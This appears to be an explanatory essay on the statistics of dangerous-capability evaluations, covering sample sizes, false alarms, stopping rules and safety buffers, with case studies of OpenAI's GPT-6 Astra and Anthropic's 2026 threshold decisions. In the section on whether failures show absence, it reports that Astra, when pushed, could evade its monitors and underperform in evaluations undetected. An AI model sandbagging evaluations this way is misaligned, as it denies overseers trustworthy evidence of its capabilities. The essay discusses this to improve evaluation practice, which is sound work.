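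If a miss would cost 19 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%.

False alarms can do harm by triggering unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. For example, security teams write proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for such exploits, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders wider access. Most of this disruption predates Astra, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High for cyber capability, completed just 5% without that access.

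A good reason to give missed capabilities more weight than false alarms is that a developer can later remove an unnecessary restriction but can't undo a successful attack. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can complete a dangerous task at least 10% of the time, and that otherwise it can't do the task at all. The probability that it can do the task is at most 13% after ten failures and just under 5% after 20. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, 20 failures would justify treating the model as below the threshold, but ten would not. The number of failures needed depends on the starting estimate, and evaluators who began at 60% would need 32.

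### Choosing the number of runs

Evaluators can also choose a sample size without estimating that starting probability. They decide on the lowest success rate they must not overlook, p, and how large a chance of missing it they will tolerate:

number of runs = ln(tolerated chance of a miss) / ln(1 - p)

For a 95% chance of at least one success when p is 10%, this gives 28.4, so they need 29 runs.

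| Lowest success rate that matters | Runs for a 20% chance of a miss | Runs for a 5% chance | Runs for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

At about $85 per run, 29 runs of The Last Ones would cost roughly $2,500.

The lowest success rate that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can afford. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 117 such runs and would have an even chance of at least one success if p were 0.6%. Evaluators would need 506 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. Evaluators need about 4.3 times as many runs as the attacker (ln(0.05) / ln(0.5)), whatever the attacker's budget, to be 95% sure of detecting a capability that gives the attacker an even chance. This assumes that both use equally good set-ups and that failed attempts don't alert anyone.

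### Testing one checkpoint after another

Developers often test several checkpoints of a model during training. Suppose that twelve checkpoints are all below the threshold, but each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, for instance because a lucky score passes an indicative threshold or the scoring program makes a mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 - 0.95^12 = 46%

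If the checkpoints attempt the same tasks, their results will probably be correlated and the chance will be lower.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.4% per checkpoint. This would require a stricter standard for raising an alarm, which would lead to more misses. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would cut the overall chance of a false alarm to about 3%. But if each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A developer worried about misses could apply temporary safeguards after the first alarm and remove them only if a larger test finds nothing.

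Repeating a test only when the result is unwelcome makes a developer much more likely to release a dangerous model. If each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, a single test will miss it 20% of the time. But a developer that allows itself up to three tests, and releases the model as soon as one finds nothing, will release a dangerous model 49% of the time.

### Rules to settle before the first run

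A stopping rule prevents this kind of selective repetition. For example, evaluators could agree to stop at the first verified success or after 29 failures. If the model succeeds in 30% of runs, they will need about three runs on average. If they break the rule and stop after ten failures, their chance of missing a model that succeeds in 10% of runs rises from 5% to 35%.

The evaluators also need to agree on what counts as success before they see the results. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw to exploit. The model failed, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take full control. This might count as success in a test of whether Astra can attack old software, but it is weak evidence that Astra can exploit an unfamiliar flaw. If the team chooses between these interpretations after seeing the result, it may choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

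*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) suggests registering new tests before running them. The registration would state the results to expect if current estimates of danger are accurate and those to expect if the estimates are too low.

The definition of the threshold can change too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the new wording appears more demanding, so a finding under one version may not hold under the other.

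### Safety margins

A developer needs time to add safeguards, so it should start preparing them before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose it considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and expects the horizon to double every four months. It tests every three months and needs two months to prepare safeguards. In those five months, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of two, the developer should start preparing safeguards when a test shows about 8 hours.

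Barnett and Thiergart point out that Anthropic's first scaling policy and Google DeepMind's safety framework both included a safety buffer of this kind. Such buffers assume that an easier precursor capability will appear well before the dangerous one. If the gap is smaller than expected, the dangerous capability could arrive between two tests. The precursor might also appear at the same time as the dangerous one, or not at all. A breakthrough in elicitation could improve both capabilities at once, so testing more often doesn't guarantee a warning.

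### How test sensitivity affects early warning

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how late a warning might come. It represents danger as a single number that rises as AI systems improve. Each level has a test sensitivity, r, the rate at which tests detect that a system has reached it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The model rules out false alarms by assuming that tests never detect a level above the system's true one.

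Suppose a system's true level is y and the threshold is y*. Divide the range between them into many thin slices. The tests for each slice have a small chance of detecting the system's ability, and the crossing goes unnoticed only if all of them fail. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

chance of missing the crossing = exp(-∫ r(u) du), from y* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(-k × (y - y*)). The calculation is like the one for repeated runs, except that each further step in capability gives evaluators another chance to notice.

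In the paper's examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the reported results. The delay is how far past the threshold a system has gone, on average, when the tests detect the crossing, excluding cases where they never detect it.

| Sensitivity at levels 5 to 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay |
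|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

A set of tests can work well up to the threshold and still miss the crossing because too few of the tests lie beyond it. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. Evaluators could no longer see danger rising toward the threshold, however, if all the tests were concentrated beyond it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

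More runs can make a test more sensitive, but they can't help at difficulty levels where it has no tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much more capable Astra's successors are.

The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can produce false alarms, and danger has more than one dimension. Nobody has yet estimated r for a real set of evaluations. The model can help developers decide where to add tests, but it can't give the actual chance that a developer will miss a crossing.

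### Whether failures can show that a capability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart accept that test results can predict performance on similar questions from the same set, but they object to inferring from a model's failures that it lacks a capability. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have brought out everything a model can do. A model that manages only some parts of a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt, and one that narrowly fails at every part might improve enough in the same way. They conclude that evaluations can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", but can't guarantee that a model is safe before then.

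In their companion paper on regulation, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. A model that repeatedly failed the tests would be cleared only if the developer could also defend the tasks and elicitation methods it used.

The main reply is that a developer can judge a model to be below the threshold if the probability of danger is low enough, without proving that the model lacks the capability. The developer could measure how much the model improves with $1 million of elicitation work and use this to forecast a range for its performance with $10 million. If the upper end of the 95% range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. If such forecasts later tended to be too low, the developer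 could widen the range.

This reply is convincing for a well-defined task and an attacker with limited resources, but less so when someone might invent a much better method. A forecast based on small prompt improvements would probably have missed GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows with a new scaffold.

Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem for the reply. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without being pushed. But if a model did underperform deliberately, 29 failures would be weak evidence about its ability, and the probability calculated from them would be meaningless.

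### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability is Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

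OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI based this on several days of preliminary evaluations and on expert judgement, but published no scores, numbers of runs, confidence intervals or token budgets. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. In effect, it accepted the disruption of a possible false alarm while it gathered more evidence.

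On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. By then it had tested the model on 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, choosing recent ones to reduce the risk that Astra was relying on memory. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that that version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

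The security company Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

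These results prove that Astra can break into some well-protected systems without help. They are weaker evidence that it can do the same to "many" hardened critical systems, as the first condition requires. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose stronger safeguards, which is reasonable if it considers a miss much worse than a false alarm.

The September documents report more about the tests than the August announcement does, but they don't always give the number of attempts. *Path to Astra* gives the number of recent flaws but not how often Astra attempted each. The system card reports five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench and four per task on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test. It describes the browser and operating-system successes in detail but doesn't say how many attempts OpenAI made, so readers can't tell whether each success came on the first attempt or the tenth.

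The card includes 95% intervals for some tests of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, but its text gives the cyber scores as single numbers. It mentions a token cap for ExploitGym but doesn't state its size. For the expert-led tests, it reports hours and a limit of 64 subagents instead of tokens. OpenAI warns that all its results are lower bounds, since longer runs, fine-tuning or better scaffolds could reveal more capability.

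### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic relies more openly on comparisons and overall judgement. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It also judged that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because the model was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

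Part of the safety case for Opus 5 was that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also compares the new model with a more capable one. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of measuring absolute danger, but small errors can build up if each new model becomes the standard for the next. Suppose a test can't reliably detect improvements below 10 percentage points. Five successive models could each improve by 5 points, or 25 points in total, without any comparison showing a clear change.

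According to *Section 2*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. The summary also says that the conclusion for Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that earlier model but argued that the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

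Anthropic sometimes avoids the decision by acting as though a model had crossed the threshold. In its risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it will write sabotage risk reports to the standard of its AI R&D-4 threshold for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so it doesn't have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of the models' capabilities. This policy makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, such as when it only leads to an extra report. It would be harder to justify for safeguards that prevent many people from using a model.

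Anthropic's reporting of its tests is also uneven, as the missing intervals in the Mythos Preview biology trial showed. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic first reported that one test had a limit of 1 million tokens, then corrected this six days later to an unlimited budget.

### One success or reliable success

Counting a single success is easiest to justify when the result is reusable. If a model finds an unknown flaw once in 100 runs and writes a working exploit, an attacker can reuse that exploit without needing the model to find the flaw again. Evaluators can check the exploit by running it repeatedly, even if they can't get the model to rediscover the flaw. ExploitBench similarly gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control.

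Reliability matters more when every attack requires new work or a failed attempt warns the defenders. A model with a 1% success rate may then pose little danger, even if it has succeeded once. A single success could also come from a scoring error or an unusually easy target. Requiring two successes reduces this risk but takes more runs. If the model succeeds in 10% of runs, evaluators need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 46 for the same chance of seeing at least two.

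The same results can look quite different depending on whether the standard is solving a task at least once or how often the model succeeds. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack tasks, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine solved tasks are the more useful figure if an attacker can retry, while the 59% is more useful if the attacker gets a single chance.

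A threshold could specify how much money and how many attempts the attacker has. OpenAI's Critical definition uses the word "can" without specifying a success rate or a budget. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore expect about three times as many successes with Astra. A threshold based only on whether a model has ever succeeded would not reflect this increase in danger.
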